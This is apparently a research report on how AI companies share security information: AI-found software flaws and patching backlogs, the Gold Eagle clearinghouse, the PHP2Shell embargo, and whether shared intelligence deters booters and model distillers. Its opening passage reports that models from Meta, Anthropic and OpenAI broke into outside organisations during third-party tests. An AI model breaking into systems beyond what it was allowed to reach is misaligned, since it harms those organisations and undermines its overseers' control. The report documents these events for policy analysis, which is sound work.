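OpenAI's announcement reached every developer at the same time, including those outside the Forum. A private warning could have reached them earlier, perhaps as soon as OpenAI realised that its models were responsible. It is not publicly known whether OpenAI sent one, but Anthropic says it began its search after the public disclosure.

Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reported that models from Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI had all broken into outside organisations during tests with one company, Irregular. (OpenAI's case with Irregular was separate from the Hugging Face incident.) Anthropic notified Irregular on 27 July, and Irregular could have checked its other customers' tests and warned them the same day. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* confirms that the company carried out a review, but the dates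 when it warned each customer aren't public. Those dates would directly measure private sharing, because the customers used the same supplier and had the same kind of fault.

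## Has sharing AI-discovered software flaws sped up patching?

Sharing AI-discovered flaws has probably sped up some repairs, but many software makers now have more reports than they can act on. AI developers reported thousands of flaws in other organisations' software during 2026, and most still have no known patch. Where volunteers have to fix the flaws an AI company finds, reports have been arriving six or seven times as fast as patches. Companies that used the new AI models on their own code did much better. Mozilla, for example, fixed 271 flaws in a single version of its Firefox browser.

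### Lending the model or reporting the flaw

An AI developer can give a software maker access to a model that is good at finding flaws, or it can search the maker's software and report flaws through coordinated disclosure. Giving the maker access removes the delay from reporting, because the maker itself finds the flaws it has to fix.

Anthropic does both under Project Glasswing, which it launched on 7 April 2026. It gave about 50 partners that build or maintain software much of the internet depends on access to Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic was withholding the model from the public because attackers could use it to break into systems. Anthropic's 22 May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), reported that the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws (rated high or critical). Cloudflare alone found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found 271 flaws, over ten times as many as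 it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model.

Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and reuse. Many of the maintainers who look after this code are volunteers. Six outside security firms check the model's findings before most maintainers see them. The firms reproduce each flaw, judge its severity and write a report. Some maintainers ask for the unchecked findings, which Anthropic sends them directly.

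OpenAI's equivalent programme is Daybreak. *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (August 2026) describes two levels of access for defenders OpenAI has approved. Daybreak Blue gives them OpenAI's general models without the usual filters on security requests, which can also block legitimate work. Daybreak Red adds models trained specifically for security research. On OpenAI's own test of advanced requests, such as getting around a login system, the specialised model completed 95%, while the general model with Blue access completed 2%.

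OpenAI reports flaws to other companies too. Its researchers found two in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, and Google has fixed at least one. In another OpenAI project, *Patch the Planet* (2026), security engineers review findings first to spare maintainers the work. OpenAI says more than 30 open-source projects, including Python and the download tool cURL, have agreed to take part.

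The table gives the counts that the two companies have published.

| Software, and date of the count | Found | Confirmed | Reported | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open source scanned by Anthropic, 22 May | 23,019 | 1,587 | 1,596 | 97 |
| Open source scanned by Anthropic, 2 November | 37,966 | 6,009 | 5,087 | 629 |
| Glasswing partners' own software, 22 May | Over 10,000 | No total | Not needed | No total |
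| Firefox 150, 22 May | 271 | 271 | Not needed | 271 |
| Chrome's V8 engine (OpenAI), 10 August | 2 | 2 | 2 | At least 1 |
| An operating system kernel (OpenAI), 10 August | Over 400 | No total | In progress | No total |

The November figures come from Anthropic's (2026) online dashboard. Coopersmith (2026) copied the May totals for reported and fixed flaws to a security mailing list in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*. The 1,587 flaws confirmed in May include only those the model had rated as serious, and the partners' total also covers only serious flaws. In May, Anthropic had reported more flaws than the firms had confirmed because it sent many of them unchecked.

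OpenAI has published a much larger number for Codex Security, its tool for scanning customers' code. Help Net Security's *OpenAI wants AI to fix vulnerabilities, not just find them* reports more than 500,000 findings that were "automatically determined to be fixed" across 30,000 codebases since March. That total relies on automatic checks, so it isn't comparable with Anthropic's count of patches that maintainers have released.

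### The slowest stage

Anthropic says human review is the step that limits how many flaws it can report, and the queue for review is long. By 2 November the outside firms had reviewed 6,376 of the 37,966 candidates, and Anthropic had sent another 3,225 straight to maintainers. Nobody outside the company had looked at the remaining 28,000 or so. Up to 4,100 more had passed review but had not reached a maintainer, though some of these were flaws that maintainers already knew about or were unlikely to fix.

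Maintainers patch flaws even more slowly than Anthropic reports them. Between 22 May and 2 November, Anthropic reported another 3,491 flaws, about 21 a day, and learned of 532 more patches, about 3 a day. If Anthropic doubled the number of reviewers, maintainers would receive more reports, but there is little reason to think they would release more patches.

Some flaws may be unpatched only because they were reported recently, but that can't explain most of the gap. Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws by 22 May, more than five months before the November count. Even if all 629 patches fixed flaws from that group, 967 of those flaws, or about 60%, still had no known patch. The true number of unpatched flaws could be somewhat lower, because maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it and some of the unchecked reports were probably wrong.

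In May, Anthropic said that a serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average. Maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws it had reported by then, so the average presumably covers only the quicker repairs. Some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to design patches.

A flaw in nginx, a widely used web server, shows how fast a fix can come when the maker has a security team. The security firm Calif writes in *Claude + Humans vs nginx* that it found the flaw with Claude's help in February 2026 and reported it on 10 March. F5, the company behind nginx, acknowledged the report the next day and released a fix on 24 March, 14 days after Calif's report. Calif had known about the flaw for at least 10 days before reporting it, and possibly for more than a month.

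Companies can patch even faster when they fix their own code. Anthropic's customers used another of its tools, Claude Security, to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Anthropic attributed the difference mainly to the customers repairing their own code, whereas most open-source fixes depend on volunteers. The flaws in the customers' code may also have been easier to fix.

In all of these counts, a flaw is considered fixed once the maintainer has released a patch, even if hardly anyone has installed it.

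#### How reliable the counts are

Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that sells information about vulnerabilities, checked Anthropic's records about five months into the project. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026), he found 421 patched flaws on the dashboard but only 202 in the ledger that is supposed to list them individually. Anthropic had updated the ledger in bulk only twice, so delay may explain part of the difference.

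The ledger lets Anthropic record a flaw before it is safe to describe. For each finding, the company publishes a hash, a short code calculated from the full description. Nobody can work out the flaw from the hash, but once Anthropic publishes the description, anyone can recalculate the hash and check that it matches. A match proves only that the description existed when Anthropic published the hash. The earlier dates in the ledger come from Anthropic's own records, so outsiders can't check how long the company held a flaw before reporting it.

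Garrity also found that maintainers rated the flaws as less serious than Claude did. Among findings both rated, Claude classed 91.5% as high or critical, while maintainers classed 51.3% that way. Garrity cites cURL lead developer Daniel Stenberg's experience with five findings from Mythos, of which three were false alarms, one was an ordinary bug, and one was a real vulnerability. Five findings are too few to contradict the outside firms, which confirmed 94.2% of the findings they reviewed.

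Schneier was more sceptical in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* and complained that the company withheld details and asked people to trust it. Withholding details is normal while flaws remain unpatched. Anthropic follows the industry's usual practice of publishing them 90 days after discovery or about 45 days after a patch, whichever comes first.

#### Would makers have found the flaws anyway?

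Some of Anthropic's reports saved no time because a fix already existed. Garrity counted 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. VulnCheck also describes a flaw in the encryption software OpenSSL for which another firm, AISLE, supplied a fix well before Anthropic's report.

Such overlap will probably become more common as more people search the same code with similar models, and it is more likely the longer a finding waits for review. The Firefox result suggests less overlap, because Mozilla had already searched its code with an older model and missed most of what Mythos found. Mozilla might not have found those flaws for a long time otherwise.

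No one appears to have compared how long similar flaws take to fix with and without a report from an AI company. Published figures do show that many software makers learned of flaws they hadn't known about, and that those with paid engineers often fixed them quickly.

### Three industry hubs

Software companies set up three hubs in the summer of 2026 to handle the large number of reports. *Gold Eagle*, an essay by Luta Security founder Katie Moussouris, summarises what each does. Akrites, run by the Linux Foundation, coordinates disclosure. Athena, from the software security firm Chainguard, organises findings. Lightwell, from IBM and Red Hat, sells fixes.

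Lightwell comes closest to addressing the slowest stage, repair, because customers can pay for fixes that volunteers have no time to make. Better coordination can save maintainers from handling the same report twice, but they still have to write the patch.

Having several hubs complicates reporting a flaw. Dan Lorenc, Chainguard's chief executive, told Cybersecurity Dive in August that every discovery would involve "some flowchart about who you tell in what order". He said he and the other organisers hoped to work well together and with the government's clearinghouse.

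### Gold Eagle, the government's clearinghouse

President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026 required the government to create an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse that would coordinate the search for software flaws, confirm them, and help decide which patches should come first. The White House launched it on 14 July under the name Gold Eagle.

The Treasury Department leads the Gold Eagle initiative, and CISA helps run it. According to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026), the Defense Department, open-source organisations and operators of critical infrastructure also take part, and the White House expected Anthropic to join. At the launch, the administration didn't say which agency would handle daily operations or how it would protect the data.

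Reports enter through VINCE, the Vulnerability Information and Coordination Environment. This is a platform at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, which the federal government funds. The institute also runs the CERT Coordination Center, a long-established team that puts people who find flaws in touch with those who can fix them. As the institute described the process to Cybersecurity Dive, a report should travel like this:

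1. Someone who has found a flaw submits it to VINCE.
2. Software, including AI, analyses the report and ranks it against others.
3. The CERT Coordination Center receives the ranked report and decides whether to start a coordinated disclosure.

After that, the maker still has to write a patch and users have to install it. The executive order describes the collaboration as voluntary, and Gold Eagle coordinates repairs without ordering anyone to make them. Researchers can still report flaws directly to the maker, and most probably will.

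The government has published little about Gold Eagle since its launch. A CISA fact sheet of 14 August described it as software for taking in reports produced with AI, confirming them and removing duplicates. As of early December, there appears to be no public count of the reports it has received or the flaws it has helped to fix.

#### What supporters expect

Supporters hope that a clearinghouse will reduce duplicate reports, help prioritize fixes and publicize patches. Moussouris, one of its main critics, told Cybersecurity Dive that checking reports before they reach maintainers and sending fixes to everyone affected would have "real value if it is executed well".

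The strongest argument for sharing is that it could help maintainers set priorities. If they patch 3 flaws for every 21 that Anthropic reports, it matters a great deal which 3 they choose. The model's severity ratings are only a rough guide, because maintainers rated many of the flaws as less serious. Government agencies know which industries criminals and foreign spies are targeting, so they could tell maintainers which flaws to fix first.

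Removing duplicates would probably help less, at least with Anthropic's reports. Garrity found that only two of the ledger's 2,736 entries were marked as duplicates. But the ledger can't show how often different companies report the same flaw, which is where a clearinghouse could save the most work. As Moussouris pointed out, a clearinghouse can only coordinate the organisations that take part, so researchers elsewhere will go on choosing what to scan for themselves.

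Lorenc thought checking reports was becoming less necessary because organisations had got better at separating real flaws from AI-generated nonsense. He saw more value in telling people about flaws and how to respond to them. That could speed up the deployment of patches, over which AI companies and maintainers have little control. For example, a hospital may not know that one of its machines contains a faulty open-source component, and an official notice could prompt it to check.

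Deciding which patches to install first is harder than deciding which flaws to fix first. Moussouris argues that no single list from a central body would suit a hospital, a bank and a federal agency, because each depends on different systems.

#### What critics fear

Moussouris said that the CERT Coordination Center couldn't afford enough analysts. Reports could then wait weeks or months before anyone read them, which would delay sharing further. This is a serious concern because Anthropic has six security firms reviewing its findings and still can't keep up.

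Treasury's role also drew criticism, although the department had some claim to lead because large banks were among the first companies to use Mythos. Moussouris said it had no experience coordinating disclosures and lacked the relationships with researchers and software makers that the CERT Coordination Center and CISA had built. Alex Stamos, chief security officer at the code security firm Corridor, noted that Congress had given this job to CISA, which has since lost staff and partnerships. He wanted the government to rebuild CISA instead.

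Stamos also saw no need for a government clearinghouse because he thought private companies were already doing the work well. Noah Ringler, a former AI policy lead at the Department of Homeland Security, questioned why the government didn't give more money to existing bodies. Gold Eagle partly addresses this concern by using VINCE, though experts also had doubts about that platform's funding. Stamos and Lorenc work for companies that sell software security, and Moussouris's firm advises organisations on handling vulnerabilities, so all three have a commercial interest in how this work is divided.

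The critics' other main objection is that Gold Eagle stores reports of unpatched flaws in one place, where attackers could steal them. Gekker and colleagues saw the same danger in an AI-ISAC. A report is most valuable to an attacker before the patch exists, so the risk grows with the backlog and would shrink if the clearinghouse got flaws fixed quickly. Companies may also have their own reasons not to share. *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub* (Pape, 2026) reports a lawyer's warning that a bank's submissions could expose it to regulators or lawsuits.

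#### The missing baseline

Moussouris urged the government to record how well patching was working before Gold Eagle changed anything, because otherwise "nobody will ever know if this helped". In her essay, she proposed measuring the share of flaws that makers fix, how long the fixes take, and how often the same bug returns.

July was already late to collect a baseline for patching speed. AI had changed the number of reports since the spring, so figures from 2025 would describe a very different workload. Patching could slow down after July even if Gold Eagle was helping, because there were more flaws to fix. The government could account for this by comparing flaws that go through VINCE with equally severe ones that researchers report directly to software makers in the same months.

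### The PHP flaws of October 2026

Two critical flaws in PHP, the programming language behind about 70% of websites, could let an attacker run code on a server without logging in. Security researchers called the flaws PHP2Shell. Many organisations knew about them before the public did, so the case shows both what private warning can achieve and how it can fail.

*PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over yet* (Whittaker, 2026) traces the problem to bugs that researchers found in 2024 but that went unfixed because nobody could exploit them then. *A structural failure* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the PHP Foundation, which supports the language's development, admitted it had known of one flaw in 2024 and stalled for months. Earlier in 2026, Calif used AI to develop working attacks and reported them to the Foundation. The Hacker News also credits researchers at OpenAI and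 the security firm Wiz with finding and reporting the flaws.

The Foundation then prepared the patches in secret with the companies that would have to distribute them. They worked under an embargo, an agreement to keep quiet until a set date.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Friday 16 October | A researcher tells Chainguard that a PHP problem is coming; Chainguard finds the flaw itself that night |
| Saturday 17 October | Chainguard receives the full details; Amazon records an attempted attack |
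| Monday 19 and Tuesday 20 October | Details leak, and the planned release moves from 22 to 21 October |
| Wednesday 21 October, 07:41 UTC | Chainguard publishes fixed versions of PHP |
| Wednesday 21 October, 14:00 UTC | The PHP team releases its patches; widespread attack activity begins soon afterwards |
| By 26 October | Attacks have succeeded against decoy servers that a researcher set up |
| 30 October | No wave of mass break-ins, but many servers remain unpatched |

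Chainguard's part of the timeline comes from Lorenc's account, reported in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo* (Barnes, 2026). The start of the attacks comes from *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026), and SC Media UK reported the successful attacks on decoys. *PHP2Shell postmortem* (Irei, 2026) reports that the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites during the emergency.

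#### What the private warning gained

Nils Adermann, a board member of the PHP Foundation, counted close to 100 vendors working under the embargo. The PHP team's news page, *PHP 8.6.0 RC5 available for testing* (2026), confirms that the makers of Linux distributions received the patches in advance. Most servers get PHP as part of a Linux distribution, and early access let the makers prepare their own packages before attackers could study the fix. Without it, they would have had to start on 21 October, at the same time as attackers.

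The team also used the time before release to prepare advice for people who couldn't update at once, such as turning off a feature that tracks upload progress. When the team later announced a third, less likely flaw, anyone who had followed this advice was already protected. The team also provided fixes for three old versions of PHP that it no longer supported.

Whittaker concluded that the embargo had largely held and had probably prevented many break-ins. That is plausible, but the lack of mass attacks may also be because the flaws were hard to exploit and publicity had put operators on alert. Nobody has published figures comparing how quickly servers got the patch through companies inside and outside the embargo.

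Private warning did not help operators who didn't know what software they were running. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) describes how these operators spent the day of the release working out whether they used PHP, where to get the package and how to confirm that it had installed.

#### What the leak cost

The leak gave vendors one day less to prepare. Poireault (2026) reported the leak in *Critical PHP Vulnerabilities Leaked Ahead of Scheduled Security Patch* on the morning of the release. Chainguard published its fixed versions more than six hours before everyone else, while some distributors were still preparing their packages. Anyone could compare Chainguard's new version with the old one to see what had changed, while most of the web was still unpatched.

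Lorenc defended the early release by saying that Chainguard had found the flaw with little effort, that much was already public, and that several security companies had told the group they were seeing attacks. Adermann replied that those companies had seen only people probing for a weakness, and that no one had confirmed a working attack. Amazon's record from 17 October partly supports Lorenc because it shows that someone had tried to exploit the flaws before the patch, but it doesn't prove that anyone broke in.

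The two also disagreed about who had been told. Lorenc said he notified the group immediately, while Adermann said Chainguard had acted without contacting the PHP team. The PHP team had reserved the right to release the patches sooner if details became public or attacks began, and had already used that right to move the date. Barnes thought Chainguard had made the wrong call because someone is always probing, so an embargo that ends at the first probe is worthless. No major harm from the six-hour gap has come to light, but members of the next group may find it harder to trust each other.

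Chainguard's discovery on 16 October may be a bigger worry for embargoes than the dispute is. Lorenc says the company knew only that something was coming in PHP. It found the flaw the same night using its own tools and a frontier AI model, with a basic prompt to look for serious vulnerabilities. An attacker with a similar model and the same hint might have found it too. Whittaker suggests that whoever attacked before the release had either stolen the details or found the flaw independently.

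If a hint is enough, each additional company in an embargo adds more risk than it used to. A group of 100 vendors can prepare more packages than a group of 10, but it has more people who might mention that a PHP patch is coming. Shorter embargoes would reduce that risk but give vendors less time to prepare.

The case also shows that a warning may not lead to action until someone proves the danger. The Foundation had known about one flaw for roughly two years, and working attacks built with AI apparently got it fixed within months. The same work could have helped attackers if it had leaked before the fix, so sharing a convincing report can also be dangerous.

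### Findings that go to the government first

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced in their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* that each had separately discovered mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. They had told the US government before the announcement. They named no algorithms and are withholding their methods.

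Anthropic and OpenAI both have policies for reporting ordinary flaws to whoever can fix the software. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* covers open-source code and products it has permission to study, and OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) covers reports to vendors and maintainers. These policies don't work as well for a weakness in a cryptographic algorithm, because thousands of products may use the algorithm and no single maker can patch them all. The usual remedy is to replace the algorithm everywhere, which can take years.

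A public description would therefore have given attackers a long time to use the weakness. Telling the government first let officials begin protecting the most sensitive systems. On 2 December, three days before the announcement, the National Security Agency urged operators of the most sensitive US networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to newer standards designed to withstand quantum computers. The companies say the weaknesses don't affect those standards. Both have brought their own move forward to the first half of 2027.

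This makes the warning useful even without the details, because an organisation that doesn't know which algorithm is weak still knows what to switch to. But it can't tell which systems to change first, and some organisations may spend money replacing sound cryptography. The Financial Times reported that the findings don't break RSA-2048, a standard used in online finance, which narrows the possibilities a little.

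Others have had to rely on the US government for information. Britain's cybersecurity agency learned of the discovery from a US briefing and, according to The Record, confirmed that it was new, valid and relevant to algorithms now in use. Countries without close ties to Washington may know no more than the public does. The National Security Agency also collects foreign intelligence, so it could have reasons to want a weakness left unfixed in other countries' systems while it fixes it in US systems.

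The companies said there was no immediate threat to the public, and the British agency agreed. But two companies found such weaknesses independently, which suggests that a third could too, and it might not tell anyone. Until that happens, the secrecy gives organisations time to replace their cryptography, but they can use that time only if they start now.

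## Does sharing intelligence deter attackers?

Nobody has shown that sharing between AI companies makes attackers try less often. The companies publish how many accounts they close and how much distillation, or copying of their models, they trace to rivals. By those counts, distillation grew in the months after OpenAI, Anthropic and Google began working together against it. The best measurements of attacks themselves come from crackdowns on websites that sell denial-of-service attacks. The most effective crackdowns cut attacks by 20% to 40% for six to thirteen weeks.

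### The argument, step by step

The case for deterrence has four steps. Sharing makes defenders more likely to detect an attack, detection leaves the attacker worse off, attackers notice the increased risk, and they have no easy substitute. If any step fails, attackers carry on or go elsewhere.

Suppose an attacker gains *G* from a successful attack, loses *L* if caught, and spends *C* on the attempt. The best alternative is worth *S*, which is zero if the only alternative is to give up. If *p* is the chance that a defender stops the attack, the attacker goes ahead as long as

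(1 − *p*)*G* − *pL* − *C* > *S*

Sharing can greatly reduce an attacker's expected gain without stopping the attack. Suppose *G* is 100, *L* is 20 and *C* is 10, and sharing raises the chance of detection from 30% to 60%. The attacker's expected gain falls from 54 to 18. An attacker with no alternative still attacks, because 18 is still positive, and would give up only if the chance of detection passed 75%. An attacker who could gain 40 by using a different AI provider switches to that provider and attacks from there.

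The *p* in the formula is the attacker's own estimate, which may be wrong. Companies that share intelligence secretly may catch more attackers without discouraging any, at least until attackers work out why they are losing accounts.

### Sharing does find more offenders

Lantern, a programme against online child sexual exploitation, provides reasonable support for the first step. The Tech Coalition, an industry alliance, runs Lantern. Members share "signals" such as web addresses, account details, keywords and hashes of known images and files. A company that receives a signal must investigate for itself before closing an account.

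The figures below come from the Tech Coalition's *Lantern 2024 Transparency Report* and the Tech Coalition's *Lantern transparency report 2025*.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies enrolled by the end of the year | 26 | 31 |
| New signals | Nearly 300,000 | 983,602 |
| Enforcement against accounts | Over 100,000 | 31,504 |
| Enforcement against web addresses | Over 135,000 | 27,646 |
| Enforcement against images, videos and other content | Over 7,000 | 17,778 |

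These actions add to whatever the company that sent the signal had already done. In one case, Meta shared what it knew about a man distributing abuse material. Block, which runs the payment service Cash App, used this to find 18 accounts it suspected of buying or selling such material. The Tech Coalition says the payments would have been hard to recognise otherwise. Microsoft then found several linked Xbox accounts.

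The numbers are weak evidence about deterrence, though. Members shared more than three times as many signals in 2025 as in 2024 but acted against less than a third as many accounts. Deterrence is not the only possible explanation for that drop. Fewer of the 2025 signals contained account information, some described old activity that the recipients had already dealt with, and offenders had changed tactics to avoid detection. Companies report their results voluntarily, and 26 did so for 2025. The Tech Coalition itself warns that changes from year to year partly reflect how companies process signals and keep records.

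A rise would have been equally ambiguous, because Lantern counts enforcement against offenders who were caught, and that count can't show how many others gave up.

Some offenders seem to return after a ban or move to other platforms. Roblox used a Lantern signal to find new accounts linked to a user it had already banned. BSR, a consultancy that assessed Lantern's effects on human rights, warned that offenders may move to smaller platforms with fewer moderators. It saw Lantern as a way to help those platforms, which is an argument for wide membership.

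### How long a crackdown lasts

A denial-of-service attack floods a target with traffic until it stops responding. Websites called booters sell such attacks for perhaps $10 or $20 a month, often to young people who want to knock an opponent out of an online game. Police have closed many booters since 2016, and researchers have good data on how the number of attacks changed afterward.

In *Booting the Booters*, Collier, Thomas and colleagues measured attacks in two ways. They used decoy machines that look exploitable to attackers and had been recording one common type of attack since 2014. They also collected the running attack totals that booters advertise on their websites. Using the decoys' records, they built a statistical model of how many attacks to expect each week between June 2016 and April 2019, given the season and the long-term trend. They then looked for periods when attacks fell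 well below that level.

*Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) used a similar model to study two later waves of closures. The first five rows of the table come from Collier and colleagues, and the last two from Vu and colleagues.

| Event | Change in attacks | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| October 2016: a large hacking forum closes its booter market | −30% | 13 weeks |
| December 2017: sentencing over the booter vDOS | −24% | 3 weeks |
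| April 2018: police take down the booter Webstresser | −21% | 3 weeks |
| October 2018: sentencing over the Mirai botnet, a network of hijacked devices | −40% | 8 weeks |
| December 2018: the FBI seizes 15 web domains and announces three arrests | −32% | 10 weeks |
| December 2022: police seize 49 domains | −20% to −40% | About 6 weeks at most |
| May 2023: police seize 13 domains | No clear change | None |

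The first five rows probably make crackdowns look somewhat more reliable than they are. Collier and colleagues found the dips first and then matched them to events, so events that had no visible effect don't appear, and some matches could be coincidences. They also concluded that publicised court cases have no consistent effect. But differences between countries support a real effect in at least one case, the Webstresser arrests. Attacks fell significantly afterwards in the US and several European countries but not in Russia, where booter users had less reason to fear extradition.

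*DDoS Hide & Seek* (Kopp, Santanna and colleagues, 2019) examined the December 2018 operation using separate data from a major internet exchange and two internet providers. It also found only a temporary reduction.

#### Why the attacks came back

The December 2022 operation against booters, which are services that sell denial-of-service attacks, involved much of the cooperation that advocates of sharing want. Researchers tested and ranked the working booters every week, police in three countries planned the seizures, and hosting companies and domain registrars helped carry them out. The police took down 48 booters, about half of those operating at the time.

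Of those 48 booters, 25 came back, half of them within 19 hours. In May 2023 the police seized 11 booters, nine of them for the second time, and all 11 returned, typically within two days. The operators had become quicker at getting a new domain working.

Their customers were slower to return, and visits to the revived sites were 80% to 90% below the earlier level. Some operators left the market, including one who advertised the source code for sale. Yet the number of attacks recovered within about six weeks. Vu and colleagues suggest that customers moved to new booters or other methods. About a quarter of the visitors to the seized sites had tried more than one of them, so many already knew of alternatives. The effect of the December operation may also have been smaller than it appears in the table, because attacks often fall around Christmas anyway.

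The displacement was easier to see in 2018, when the FBI closed two of the three largest booters and the third ended up with about 60% of the market. The decoys recorded a lasting slowdown in the type of attack they could detect, but the booters' own attack counts began growing again in March 2019. Collier and colleagues believe that the booters had switched to botnets, whose attacks the decoys couldn't detect.

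Crackdowns can also provoke attackers. After Dutch police led the takedown of Webstresser, attacks on targets in the Netherlands rose by 146% for four weeks. Collier and colleagues attribute the rise to revenge on the police.

#### Warnings to the attackers

The cheapest intervention was an advertising campaign, which didn't shut down any booter services. From late December 2017 to June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency bought search adverts warning people who looked for booters that denial-of-service attacks were illegal. Attacks on British targets had been growing through 2017 but stopped growing while the adverts ran, while attacks on American targets kept increasing.

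According to Vu and colleagues, the campaign cost a few thousand pounds, and its effect vanished soon after it ended. Similar adverts in other European countries had mixed results. Still, the British case is good evidence for the third step of the argument, since the adverts changed only what attackers believed about the risk. An AI company could try something similar by telling a user that it has noticed suspicious prompts and shares such cases with other providers. This might deter a curious teenager, but a spy agency would probably just learn which prompts to avoid.

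#### Botnets and ransomware

Criminals who make a living from their attacks also tend to come back after police disrupt them. In January 2021 police from several countries took over the servers of Emotet, a botnet that delivered other criminals' malware, and it was active again that November. In February 2024 police led by the National Crime Agency seized the websites of the ransomware group LockBit, which opened a new one within a week. These two cases show that criminals can recover, but without a comparison group they don't show how many attacks the police prevented in the meantime.

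All these operations were stronger than anything AI companies can do by exchanging information, because police could seize websites and arrest people. A shared list of suspicious accounts is unlikely to deter attackers for longer than they did. AI companies do have one advantage, which is that attackers depend on their services and the companies can cut off access without a court order.

### Distillation after the companies joined forces

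Distillation is the closest thing to a test of deterrence among AI companies, because the accusations began before the reported cooperation and continued for months afterwards. In its February complaint, Anthropic attributed over 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 13 million to MiniMax. Bloomberg reported the cooperation through the Frontier Model Forum on 6 April, citing people familiar with the matter. From then on, the accused companies could know that their targets were sharing information.

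The largest campaigns Anthropic has described came after that. The table's June figures are from *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* (Constantin, 2026), and its September figures are from The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models*.

| Anthropic's accusation | Accused | Exchanges with Claude | Accounts |
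|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax | Over 16 million | About 24,000 |
| June 2026, covering April to June | Alibaba | Nearly 29 million | 25,000 |
| September 2026, covering May to July | Alibaba | Over 151 million | Over 3,500 |

The last two rows overlap in time, so the figures can't be added together. The September total averages about 1.6 million exchanges a day. The June total would average less than 900,000 a day even if the campaign had run only from April 30 to June 1.

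This doesn't prove that sharing failed. Anthropic may have recognised more of the traffic in September because it had better tools or tips from its rivals. Newer versions of Claude may also have been more worth copying, so there could have been even more distillation without the cooperation. But if the news in April had deterred distillers, the following months should have been quieter. There is no sign that they were, and the July campaign against OpenAI fell in that period.

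The table also shows that a count of accounts can mislead. Between the June and September accusations, the number of accounts fell by 86%, while the number of exchanges rose fivefold. On the peak day of the Alibaba campaign, the roughly 3,500 accounts made nearly 3 million exchanges, or about 850 each. The accounts in the February complaint averaged about 670 exchanges over their entire lifetimes.

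#### What detection costs a distiller

Losing an account seems to cost a distiller very little. Suppose each of the 24,000 accounts in the February complaint cost $20 to set up, or $480,000 split among three companies. If sharing let Anthropic close accounts twice as fast, the distillers would need about twice as many, which would cost them another $480,000.

For comparison, DeepSeek said publicly that training one of its models cost $5.6 million. The NSA, CISA and FBI call that figure misleading because it leaves out the value of the data DeepSeek took from American models. The extra accounts would cost less than a tenth of even that figure. The agencies also say that distillation greatly shortens development time, and that companies save money by buying premium subscriptions in bulk and sharing them among developers.

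Losing time could hurt an attacker more than losing money. If Anthropic blocks a competitor's campaign for three weeks just before a model is due, the competitor must delay the release or train on less data. Anthropic caught MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training, but hasn't shown that catching it delayed the model or made it worse.

#### What distillers do when they notice

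Distillers notice defences. According to the three agencies, distillers run quality checks to detect whether a provider is deliberately giving them worse answers, and they switch automatically to another route when one is blocked. So the third step of the argument holds for them, but they respond by adapting.

Closing accounts does almost nothing to stop a distiller that buys conversations other people have had with a model, because the buyer needs no account of its own and the provider may see only ordinary customers. Martindale (2026) describes this route in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, and suggests that it is much harder to block than direct attacks, which may be simple enough to stop.

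Anthropic also alleged in September that Chinese developers had passed their own users' data to Claude. Caixin's *Anthropic称中国大模型泄露中国用户数据给其模型用于“蒸馏”训练* (2026) lists DeepSeek, Xiaomi and Moonshot among those accused. Real users' questions are more varied than prompts written for training, so they would probably be harder to identify as part of a single campaign.

#### How the accused responded

China's Commerce Ministry said the US government's claims had no basis in fact or law, according to Caixin. Martindale reports that China threatened countermeasures if the US tried to constrain Chinese models.

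Alibaba had not answered a request for comment from the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, when the newspaper published *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) in June. The article quoted Tian Feng, who formerly led a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime. Tian called distillation a widely used technique and said the accusations were an attempt to "kick away the ladder" and hold back Chinese AI.

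That argument has some merit because American developers also distil models, though mostly their own. But it doesn't address the alleged fake accounts. More important for deterrence, the accused companies appear to have suffered little from being named. Public accusations punish a company only if customers, investors or governments it cares about believe them and object. Chinese officials have taken the companies' side, and a threat of countermeasures could make American companies more cautious about further accusations.

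### Closing accounts together, and going to court

In an early example of coordinated account closure, Microsoft and OpenAI announced in February 2024 that they had identified five state-linked hacking groups using OpenAI's models, two from China and one each from Iran, North Korea and Russia. OpenAI closed the accounts. Microsoft knew the groups from their attacks on its customers, while OpenAI could see what they did with its models. The announcement didn't include the number of attempts the groups made afterwards.

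More recent closures have the same limitation. In its September 2026 report, Anthropic describes operations it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, and says it shared intelligence with authorities and industry partners where appropriate. ThePrint reports that the disrupted campaigns included distillation by seven Chinese developers. But Anthropic chose its cases because they were new or notable, so they can't show whether misuse is rising or falling. Anthropic also says that capable attackers continuously test its safeguards, which doesn't suggest that they are discouraged.

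#### Timing

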